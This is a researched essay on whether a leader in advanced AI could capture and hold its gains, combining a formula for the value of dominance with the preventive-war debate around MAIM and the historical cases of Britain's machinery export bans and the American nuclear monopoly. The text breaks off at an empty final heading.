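# Whether a leading actor could capture and hold the value created by advanced AI

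## What the prize of dominance is, and what would shrink it

Companies and governments, especially in the United States and China, are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this competition is ordinary commerce, but some of it rests on the belief that whoever first builds a powerful enough system will gain a lasting lead in wealth and military power. People who hold this belief usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would be vastly better than people at nearly all of them.

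If the belief is right, a state that expects to fall behind has a reason to stop its rival early, and a state already ahead has a reason to keep others from catching up. Preventive action is force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, without an imminent attack. Whether it could be worth its risks depends partly on the prize of dominance: the present value of what a leader can take and keep because it leads, less the cost of keeping it. (A present value is a sum over future years in which later years count for less.)

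### The preventive argument in steps

Laid out in order, the case for preventive action over AI runs as follows.

1. A rival may pull ahead by so much that others cannot soon catch up.
2. Whoever leads will take the gains for itself.
3. The gains are vast.
4. Stopping the rival is therefore worth a war, or at least sabotage.

The reasoning is much older than AI. In *Preventive War*, Jack Levy (2011) summarizes it as "better now than later". A state that foresees its own relative decline fights while it still can, because a stronger rival will demand more of it and may attack on worse terms. He distinguishes this from preemption, which responds to an attack the state believes is imminent. He also limits the term "preventive war" to military force and treats covert action as an alternative. This second distinction is harder to maintain with AI, because hackers who ruin a computer system may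 achieve the same result as a bombing raid.

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. They start from a process they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They imagine a system that works at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and the leader's advantage might persist "for years—or indefinitely".

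They describe two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upset deterrence as well. If AI could locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or stop every incoming missile, the leader could do as it liked with its rivals. They compare this advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs.

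Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before that happens, first by spying on the leading project, then by secretly sabotaging its training, then by openly launching cyberattacks on its cooling and power, and as a last resort by firing missiles. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want states to maintain it as a deterrent. They think sabotaging a project is easier than protecting it. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long.

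The case for MAIM rests on two fears. One is that a rival will build a superintelligence, keep control of it and dominate everyone else. The other is that the rival will lose control of it, which would threaten every state, including the one that built it. Only the fear of domination depends on what a leader can capture. A government that thought the prize was close to zero could still want to sabotage a project it thought likely to escape human control, so doubts about the prize weaken at most half of the case.

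The last step of the argument, that vast gains would lead to war, also leaves out the alternatives to war. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) contains a model in which a state compares the cost of deterring a threat with the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. In that model, even a large danger justifies an attack only if deterrence would cost more. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

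### A formula for the prize

The steps about capture and size can be put into one expression:

**Prize = (sV − c) / (r + d)**

V is the value the technology creates each year, and s is the share the leader captures, meaning receives as profit, tax, cheaper goods or power. This share depends on excludability, the degree to which an owner can stop others from benefiting from a thing. The yearly holding cost, c, is what the leader spends or forgoes to keep its lead, including security, enforcement, occupation and lost trade. The discount rate is r, and the lead fades at rate d.

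Leads fade mostly through diffusion, the spread of a technique from its originator to other users by any route. Diffusion can happen through imitation, when a rival reproduces a result it can observe, or through leakage, when the technique gets out against the owner's will through spies, thieves, departing staff or careless disclosure. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it, and short lags mean a high d.

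The leader nets sV − c in the first year. If this net gain shrinks continuously at rate d and the leader discounts the future at rate r, the net gain after t years has a present value of (sV − c)e^(−(r + d)t). Adding that up over all future time gives the expression above.

Take V = 100 and r = 5 percent. The table changes one term after another.

| Share captured (s) | Holding cost (c) | Fading (d) | Prize |
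|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 800 |
| 50% | 10 | 20% a year | 160 |
| 50% | 10 | −4% a year | 4,000 |

Full and permanent capture at no cost is worth 2,000. A leader that captures half, pays 10 a year and sees its lead fade at 20 percent a year has a prize of 160, or 8 percent of that. Halving the share removes the largest amount, 1,000, but fading makes the largest proportional cut, reducing the remaining 800 to a fifth. In the bottom row, d is negative, so the lead grows, and capturing half the value at a cost is worth twice as much as full capture with a constant lead. (At −5 percent the sum has no limit, so the formula stops working.) RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* sets out conditions under which even a modest early lead would compound in this way.

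The formula makes a large simplification by assuming that the holding cost fades along with the income. Garrisons and border checks can cost as much in the tenth year as in the first. If c stays at 10 forever while the income of 50 fades at 20 percent, the income and the cost are each worth 200, so the prize is worth nothing. A leader free to give up the position would do so after about eight years, when the income had dropped to 10, and the prize would then be worth 107. The exact shape of the fading matters less. A net income of 40 a year for five years and nothing afterwards is worth 177, not far from the formula's 160.

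V is also constant here, which is a strange assumption for AI. If the yearly value and the holding cost both grew by 10 percent a year, the effect would be the same as lowering d by ten percentage points, and the 160 would become 267.

### Would abundance weaken the motive to fight?

In the preventive argument, a vast V is a reason to fight. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). He asks what two parties should want if their joint resources are about to grow a thousandfold. He measures benefit by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same however rich the party already is.

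Suppose two parties start with half a unit each. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other's holding falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90 percent, the other still has 100 units, two hundred times its starting amount. The party with the larger share has 900 units, compared with 500 under an equal split. On the logarithmic scale, an equal split already gains each party 6.9, and the extra 400 units add only 0.6.

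Drexler also argues that greed creates conflict that a fair division would avoid, so trying to take everything has a negative value after allowing for risk. If a failed grab leaves the grabber where it started, then by his numbers a grab beats an equal split at 50 percent growth when it succeeds more than 41 percent of the time. At thousandfold growth it has to succeed more than 92 percent of the time, and the threshold is higher still if failure means a ruinous war.

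An essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, qualifies the argument. Going from 50 to 90 percent of the total is worth the same 0.6 on a logarithmic scale however large the total is, so it looks small only from the starting position, next to the enormous gain both sides are about to receive. The argument therefore requires decision-makers to face something close to a single choice covering the whole expansion. If AI raises output in stages and governments bargain at each stage, every round may look like the old contest over a moderate increase. I think this is more likely, and it weakens the argument considerably.

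In his essay, Drexler also names desires that plenty does not satisfy. Some people want rank, which is relative, some want power over others, which he calls "problematic", and states want security. He says AI could help build defences so plainly defensive that they threaten nobody, but he asserts this more than he shows it. Hendrycks and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Drexler's. They hope that growing wealth will bring détente, followed by slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence with negotiated sharing of the benefits. They differ from him over how states get through the years before that.

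### What the leader gains and what the follower loses

Abundance makes dominating others less attractive, but it does much less to reduce what a state would lose by being dominated. The gain and the loss would be equal only if domination simply transferred money. An army that flattens a city gains far less than the inhabitants lose, and a government may value its own survival above any sum a conqueror could extract. Arguments for preventive action often fail to separate the gain from the loss.

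The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term decisive strategic advantage covers only the most extreme case, an advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes him in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. A state could fall well short of domination and still be able to ruin its rivals, in which case they stand to lose a great deal and it stands to gain little.

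Mateusz splits the case for an AI race into four claims that are usually made together: that AI could in principle give a state such an advantage, that American possession of it would be good, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing remains the best choice even after rivals react. He most doubts that such an advantage is feasible. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the political outcome it wanted in any of them. He also cites the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have used stone-age technology to drive off outsiders' attempts at contact. The island is a weak example because outsiders have little to gain there, as Mateusz partly concedes. His standard is also demanding, because he asks whether a leader could impose its values without unacceptable moral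 harm, and a less scrupulous leader would accept more harm.

If the leader fails to rule the follower, s falls and c rises, so the leader gains less. The follower may still suffer just as much. The wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq harmed the people living there whether or not the United States achieved its aims.

Diffusion tends to reduce both quantities. Once a follower has a technique, the leader can no longer charge it a high price or threaten to withhold the technique, and the follower can use it for its own growth and defence. The exception is a technique useful mainly for destruction. In a chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the greater danger from AGI is the spread of weapons of mass destruction to small groups. Their spread would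 weaken the leader's position and make everyone less safe.

Fearon also thinks that nuclear weapons limit both the gain and the loss. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, he argues, even massive growth from AGI would not give a country a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, at least for taking its territory. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that a strategic monopoly removes this protection. Fearon's answer is that a disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right and can't be realistically tested, while the defender can add decoys or hide weapons elsewhere. His argument is the stronger one on invasion. It is less reassuring about subnuclear dominance, where a rival can do harm through a power grid without invading,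 and it gives no reassurance to states without nuclear weapons.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than any of this. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a rival's imminent breakthrough could lead to preventive action even if the breakthrough is a fantasy.

The difference between gain and loss also affects who would strike, since a follower would attack to avoid a loss and a leader to keep a gain, along with the safety that comes with it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge both kinds of war unlikely, but think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. If they are right, the leader's prize deserves more attention than the MAIM picture gives it. Levy's work partly supports their view. He notes that weaker states rarely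 adopt a preventive war strategy against a stronger adversary whose advantage is growing, though Japan did so in 1941. He traces the motive for preventive war to the fear of decline, which a leader about to lose its monopoly would also have, and he cites evidence that people accept larger risks when they expect a loss.

Levy argues that states are more likely to fight over a power shift they think is permanent than one they think is temporary. He adds that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a follower expects to lose 100 a year forever, a loss with a present value of 2,000 at a 5 percent discount rate. A strike that sets the rival back three years only delays these losses, saving the follower about 279.

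### Where the evidence on each term lies

The share s is easiest to observe in how AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and customers divide the earnings from AI products. The evidence on d comes from three cases in which a leader tried to keep something from its rivals: Britain's bans on exporting machinery, the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, which created an urge to act before the lead expired, and Chinese developers' copying of American AI models. Enforcing the British bans also had a cost. The nuclear case bears on s as well, because a monopoly on a weapon is worth only what its owner can obtain with it.

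Controls on advanced chips are meant to lower d, but they raise c, mostly through lost sales and policing. Past occupations of conquered countries provide evidence about both s and c, since an occupier has to extract value from people who would rather not supply it. No past case settles whether d could turn negative, so the evidence on that question comes from two growth models.

We can learn little from history about the discount rate r, which depends on how much a government cares about later years. Levy observes that elected leaders suffer the political consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the value of full and permanent capture falls from 2,000 to 667, while the modest prize falls only from 160 to 114.

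## Britain's bans on exporting machines and skilled workers

For almost 150 years British law made it a crime to export certain machines, and for about a century it also banned recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers. Britain had mechanised spinning and weaving before any other country, and Parliament wanted the advantage to last. In the formula for the prize, the bans were an attempt to lower d, the rate at which a lead fades. They were not very effective at keeping machines in the country, yet Britain's share of world manufacturing kept growing for decades after Parliament repealed them.

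### The laws and the smugglers

The first ban, in 1695, covered machines for knitting stockings. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), the historian David Jeremy counts ten major laws by 1799, on trades ranging from textiles and metals to clocks, glass and mining. From 1718 Parliament also tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating.

The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed a notice of the penalties some time after 1786. Anyone who recruited an artisan to work abroad forfeited £500 and went to prison for a year. A repeat offender forfeited £1,000 for each artisan and served two years. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home lost his land and goods in Britain and the right to inherit more. Anyone who exported wool or silk tools forfeited £200 and the tools. Later acts applied similar penalties to cotton, iron and steel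 machinery and to models and plans of it. Half of each fine went to whoever brought the case.

The bans were hard to enforce because customs officers had no general system for examining outgoing cargo. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If officers seized a few parts, the owner could buy them back for a nominal sum, since hardly anyone else wanted an incomplete machine, and then export them. William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, described this to the House of Commons in 1843, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

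In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used Board of Trade records to show that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned summary of his article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Britain had few ways to identify offenders overseas. One exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself to stop American merchants from intercepting them.

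Foreign governments and firms recruited British workers fairly openly. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts that John Holker, born near Manchester, spent decades enticing English workmen to France for the French government, and that Parliament passed several of its acts in response. Witnesses in 1824 described French agents visiting English workshops, and Jeremy thinks they probably came at meal or closing times. Contracts, debts and a passport system kept recruits in France once they arrived, though some employers sent them back to England to fetch the latest machines and more colleagues.

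Mill owners took their own precautions, with high walls and gatehouses. Many artisans also refused to teach foreigners, since sharing their skills would eventually lower their wages. One Norfolk manufacturer did let foreigners in, "with caution", reasoning that seeing very complicated machinery would discourage them.

### What one person could carry

How much a ban could delay a follower depended on the machine. The spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once, was a simple wooden device that a competent carpenter could build. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and within about a year had built the first jenny known in Philadelphia. In 1783 a spinning mule, a much more complicated machine, arrived there from England. Hague had all the parts but couldn't put them together. Jeremy concludes that in the early stages of a transfer, a machine was of little use without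 a mechanic who understood it.

Samuel Slater was such a mechanic. He had apprenticed in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water frame spun cotton continuously by water power. There he learned to build the machines and manage a mill. He decided to leave Britain after reading a newspaper report that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to a machine builder and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing. He landed in New York in 1789 but went to Rhode Island instead of Philadelphia.

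At Pawtucket a merchant named Moses Brown had money, water power and some spinning frames that did not work. Slater brought no drawings, but he remembered how the machines fitted together and the order in which cotton passed through them, from carding (combing the fibres straight) to spinning. He still needed people to make the parts. A local woodworker and a family of ironworkers, the Wilkinsons, built most of them, and a Massachusetts craftsman made the wire teeth for the carding machines. The mill was spinning by the end of 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's patent.

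Builders who had the design but lacked the experience got worse results. In 1790 William Pollard of Philadelphia sought an American patent for his own version of the water frame. It seems to have had two pairs of drawing rollers, where Arkwright's had four. Jeremy says this would have seriously limited how far it could draw out the fibres.

William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, took his knowledge of machine-building abroad. After spells in Russia and Sweden, he arrived in 1799 in Verviers, a wool town in what is now Belgium, where local manufacturers employed him to build carding and spinning machines. In 1807 he set up a workshop in Liège that made machines for sale. In 1817 his son John opened a works at nearby Seraing, which later also made steam engines and iron. The district had coal, iron and generations of metalworkers, so the family could draw on suppliers much as Slater did.

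Slater gave the United States a working cotton mill, but Americans still went to Britain for later inventions. Francis Cabot Lowell obtained the design of the power loom there in 1810–1811. Cockerill's firm, by contrast, could make machines for other manufacturers on the Continent, who then no longer had to smuggle them from England.

British experts disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. In 1824 the London engineer Henry Maudslay and his colleagues told a parliamentary committee that the French could work from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow thought foreigners needed a full-size machine, not just a model. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said the French had obtained English machines but "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suspects Maudslay was judging foreigners by his own exceptional ability. Maudslay's estimate became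 more realistic once foreigners acquired precision tools for cutting metal, which he had helped develop.

### Repeal and the cost of the ban

The same committee concluded that stopping a determined artisan from leaving was "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to Hansard. It also found that the law kept some emigrants from returning, because they wrongly believed they would be punished. Parliament repealed the emigration laws that year but continued to restrict machinery. In the 1825 debates recorded in Hansard, a member objected in February that artisans could now go abroad and do the same work there. The government answered in June that manufacturers were too alarmed for it to propose repealing the machinery restrictions without more information.

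Licences then made the ban harder to understand and easier to evade. Exporters could ship steam engines and many tools freely but needed permission for other machinery. A licence holder could ship a large order in pieces over many months, and customs officers struggled to tell whether a crate was part of the licensed order. In 1842 the government began licensing exports of cotton and woollen machinery but not of machines for flax and linen, whose manufacturers had objected.

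The clearest cost of keeping the bans was the business Britain lost. Belgian machine makers exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 worth in 1838, though 1838 was a boom year and the recent average was £146,000. Gladstone blamed the ban. He told the Commons that an Italian buyer had offered to place his orders in England if the government lifted it, but then placed them in Belgium. Hansard also records another debate in which a member described a firm that had turned down £20,000 of orders while skilled machine makers were emigrating.

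Gladstone also had evidence from places where the restrictions had already eased. Machine makers in Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery because they could not compete with Lancashire, and Belgian makers complained that British imports were displacing them. If those reports were accurate, the ban had been protecting foreign machine makers from British competition.

The ban's benefit was small by comparison. Foreign manufacturers who relied on smuggled machines had paid about 50 percent more than British manufacturers did, but by 1843 they could buy comparable machines on the Continent for 20 to 30 percent more. If Britain lifted the ban, they would still pay for carriage and import duty, so they would save only 5 to 10 percent on a machine. Opponents of repeal had themselves estimated that machinery made up no more than 5 percent of the value of the finished goods, so the saving came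 to 0.25 to 0.5 percent of the price of cloth. By the same arithmetic, the original 50 percent handicap had added only 2.5 percent to that price.

Gladstone was arguing for his own bill, and his figures leave out machines that foreigners could not get, or could not operate, at any price. But even his opponents did not claim the ban was working well. Charles Hindley, who led the resistance, thought it could work if every machine maker had to give the government a list of what he built. Another member, Joseph Brotherton, guessed that smugglers took out twice as much machinery as the £500,000 worth that had passed legally through customs in the past year. The Commons backed the bill by 96 votes to 18, and the ban ended in 1843.

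### A lead that outlasted the ban

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain produced about 2 percent of the world's manufactures in 1750, a little under 10 percent in 1830 and 23 percent in 1880. Its share therefore more than doubled between 1830 and 1880, the period in which the ban broke down and ended. The United States overtook Britain between 1880 and 1900, roughly a century after Slater's mill opened, and Germany did so by 1913, when Britain's share had fallen to about 14 percent. Britain's income per person stayed above Germany's until after the Second World War.

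Bairoch's figures imply that Britain's share grew by about 1.8 percent a year from 1830 to 1880, which means d in the formula was negative over that period. The share then shrank by about 1.6 percent a year until 1913, still far slower than the 20 percent annual fading in the earlier example. The time it takes to copy a machine is clearly very different from the time it takes to catch up with an economy, and smuggling has much effect only on the first.

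The estimated rise in Britain's share of total world output, which includes farming and services, depends on the starting date. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives an eightfold rise during the industrial revolution and uses it to project the share an AI leader might reach. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates put Britain at about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870, a threefold rise. His figures show an eightfold rise only if measured from around 1500, long before the first cotton mills.

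Britain benefited from its industrial lead. British mills took much of India's cloth market, and steamships helped Britain force its way into China. By 1913 its empire held nearly a quarter of the world's people. Trade also gave Britain some protection against retaliation. An Irish linen manufacturer told Parliament that when France raised its tariff on British yarn, French weavers had to pay more for the yarn and British weavers paid less, and British linen then drove French linen out of foreign markets.

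A country can produce a large share of output without capturing a large share of the value created. British mills competed with one another, so much of the gain from mechanised spinning went to customers, at home and abroad, as cheaper cloth. The empire is also an imperfect measure of what Britain gained from the machines, because the conquest of Bengal began in 1757, before the cotton factories, and historians still dispute whether the empire as a whole repaid the cost of defending it.

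### Why most countries did not catch up

Smuggling was not enough to spread industrialisation, since most countries that were poor in 1850 are not rich today. According to estimates from ChatGDP, a blog on economic growth, income per person was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali in 1800 and is about twenty-five times higher now. The 1800 figure is rough because it relies on estimates for West Africa as a whole.

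Some of the delay was in first acquiring new techniques. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that, across 15 technologies and 166 countries, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. According to Comin (2016), lags for old technologies such as mechanical spindles were very long everywhere and much longer outside the West.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) distinguishes how late a technology reaches a country from how little the country uses it. The paper plots how the use of a technology, such as the number of telephone lines relative to national income, grows over time. The curves have nearly the same shape in every country, but they lie further to the right where the technology arrived later, and lower where the country uses less of it, even long after it arrived.

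A study of 25 technologies in 139 countries found an average adoption lag of 42 years, and that non-Western countries use a technology about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, the lags converged but the difference in intensity grew. The average income of Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the study's model, differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of this widening. Late arrival accounts for a significant part of it in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use accounts for it in the twentieth. The model measures these differences but does not explain what caused them.

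An export ban can delay a technology's arrival, but it has little direct influence on how widely people use it afterwards. The income gap kept widening for more than 150 years after Britain lifted its ban, so the ban cannot have been the main obstacle for most countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a recent update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, gives some reason to expect a different pattern in future. It finds that adoption lags have fallen from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000, and that there are early signs of countries converging in how intensively they use the newest ones.

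Low wages may be one reason manufacturers abroad made little use of the machines. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British inventors mechanised spinning because British labour was expensive relative to capital and energy. He calculates that buying a jenny returned about 38 percent a year in England and 2.5 percent in France, and lost money in India. A French or Indian manufacturer who got the jenny's design for free would still have had little reason to use it. In Allen's account, the machines spread to low-wage countries after decades of improvement had made them efficient enough to be profitable almost anywhere.

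ChatGDP makes the same general point with a robot that costs $50,000 a year. The robot saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 if it replaces one in Malawi who costs $2,000. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have collected records of what English hand spinners earned and find that their pay was low, which undermines Allen's explanation of why the jenny was invented in England. Their finding is weaker evidence against the simpler claim that a machine is a worse investment where the labour it saves is cheaper.

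### Spreading a technology at home

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that rises is the one that spreads a major technology most thoroughly through its own economy. The technologies that matter most, such as mechanised production or electricity, can improve almost every industry, but they take decades to do so. In his view, spreading them requires large numbers of ordinary engineers and mechanics more than a few brilliant inventors. Ding thinks the usual account of rising powers puts too much weight on invention. In that account, a country invents a major technology first, dominates the new industry and collects monopoly profits while rivals are shut out.

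Britain's own rise supports Ding's argument reasonably well. France had outstanding inventors, such as Jacques de Vaucanson, who built an advanced metal-cutting lathe around 1750, forty years before Maudslay did something similar in London. But Britain had far more people who could build, repair and adapt machines, and they took methods from one trade to another. Ding interprets the later American rise in the same way. Germany led in chemicals, but the United States was better at applying machine tools and standardised parts across its industries.

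Ding has only a few great powers to compare, and they differed in many ways. The United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources, so its engineers may deserve less credit than he gives them. Still, his theory explains how Britain could lose control of its machines so early yet keep its economic lead for so long, which the monopoly account does not. It also suggests, as Gladstone had noticed, that secrecy can hurt manufacturers at home. If a ban drives machine makers and inventors abroad, those manufacturers lose early access to their improvements.

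### Which followers a ban slows

Britain's bans did little to stop countries that already had capable metalworkers and investors ready to build mills. The United States and Belgium each needed only a few people with the right experience, and the bans could not keep all of those people in Britain. The bans probably made even less difference to countries where machines were unprofitable or nobody could maintain them, since most of these countries adopted machines slowly even when they were allowed to buy them.

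The bans could delay only countries that wanted a complicated new machine and could afford it but had nobody who could build or run it. Philadelphia was in that position with the spinning mule in 1783, and if Fairbairn was right, so were many French manufacturers in 1824. The delay lasted only until they found the right mechanics or acquired the tools to make their own machines. By 1843, as James Stuart-Wortley pointed out in the final debate, Britain was freely selling them those tools.

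## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when its scientists tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This is the closest case to what some people expect from advanced AI, because a single government held a technology that many thought would decide wars while its main rival worked hard to get it too. Britain's bans had covered machines that many private firms made and wanted to sell, whereas the US government was the bomb's only owner. It guarded the bomb with wartime secrecy and bought up the raw material, but its monopoly still lasted only four years and six weeks.

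### How long Americans expected it to last

American diplomatic and military plans depended on when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, so officials, scientists and journalists kept guessing. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin found estimates of two years, 20 years and never. President Harry Truman thought it would never happen, according to War on the Rocks. The table gives other forecasts. Its intelligence estimates come from Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

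| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | November 1945 | 1960–1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | About 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950–1953 |
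| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| Actual test | | 29 August 1949 |

Groves knew more than anyone about what building a bomb required, yet his forecast was among the worst. Gordin attributes the error partly to what Groves knew. Groves had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium through an Anglo-American purchasing body, and he thought the war had left the Soviet economy too damaged to build the necessary plants. These problems slowed the Soviet project more than anything else, but uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, and Groves had not allowed for how much Stalin would take from an impoverished population to get a bomb. Many physicists came closer, guessing about five years, because they respected the Soviet colleagues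 they had met before the war and thought physics was the hard part. Their reasoning was partly mistaken, since uranium and industry were the bigger obstacles.

People who said in 1945 that the Soviets were five years away said the same in 1947 and 1949, and they seldom specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Gordin thinks AGI is harder to forecast than the Soviet bomb was, because the Americans were watching one adversary and already knew every detail of the technology.

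The CIA's analysts had good evidence and dismissed it. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, could only be for extracting uranium metal from ore, and there was enough to make perhaps 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union did not have that much ore, so they concluded that the programme was going badly. Five days before the Soviet test, they repeated their forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. William Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* shows that they repeated it again about three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced it.

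The historian David Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet atomic bomb came twenty months after the deadline the government had set in 1946.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear explosions before they had any American secrets. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium, using a method that a physicist in England had published. The German invasion interrupted their work. Another physicist, Georgy Flerov, then noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. According to The New York Review of Books, he rightly concluded that there must be a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one.

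Stalin approved a small project that September, but it grew slowly until the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he made it a crash programme. The bombing had removed the largest uncertainty by showing that such a weapon worked. Steury calls this knowledge an "incalculable advantage", and secrecy could not have withheld it once the United States had used the bomb.

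The War Department revealed more that same month by publishing the Smyth Report, an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. Time's *Striking Twelve* describes it as an account of how to make an atomic bomb. Smyth explained the main ways of producing the nuclear material but left out how the plutonium bomb was put together. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time his report saved, though a follower who knows which methods succeeded can avoid spending years on ones that failed.

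Spies supplied much of what Smyth left out. In 1944 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He described implosion to the Soviets, in which ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium until it detonates, and sent a sketch with the main dimensions. He also reported how readily plutonium atoms split on their own, which Soviet physicists could not measure because they had no plutonium. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), recorded for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway says the first Soviet bomb copied the American design because the scientists were under pressure to finish quickly.

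Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, independently gave Moscow information about implosion when he was 19. He later said he did it because he feared what the United States might do with a monopoly. A report by the Federation of American Scientists suggests that other spies may have acted for the same reason, to create a balance before the West could start a preventive war. If so, some of the leaks happened because some of the people who built the bomb thought no country should hold it alone.

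Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had saved it one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) records Flerov's view that the saving was "one or two years at most", and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, says the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of one and a half to three years.

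These figures are plausible because the design was only one obstacle. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Spies could not supply either material. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, also wasted some of the early intelligence because he suspected it was a trick to make the Soviet Union spend heavily on something useless.

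The Soviet project got materials and people from Germany. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which saved a year on the first experimental reactor, according to Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. About 200 German specialists went to work in the Soviet Union. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure in making uranium metal and received the country's highest honour after the test. The Americans had tried to prevent this by removing 1,000 tons of oxide from the future Soviet zone and bombing a uranium plant near Berlin. But they could not remove the ore under the mountains of eastern Germany, which became one of the project's main sources.

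Beyond what spies supplied, the Soviet bomb required labour on an enormous scale. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, most of them miners, prospectors and builders. Many of the workers were prisoners. If spying saved the Soviets about two years, perfect American security would have extended the monopoly from four years to about six.

### What the monopoly bought

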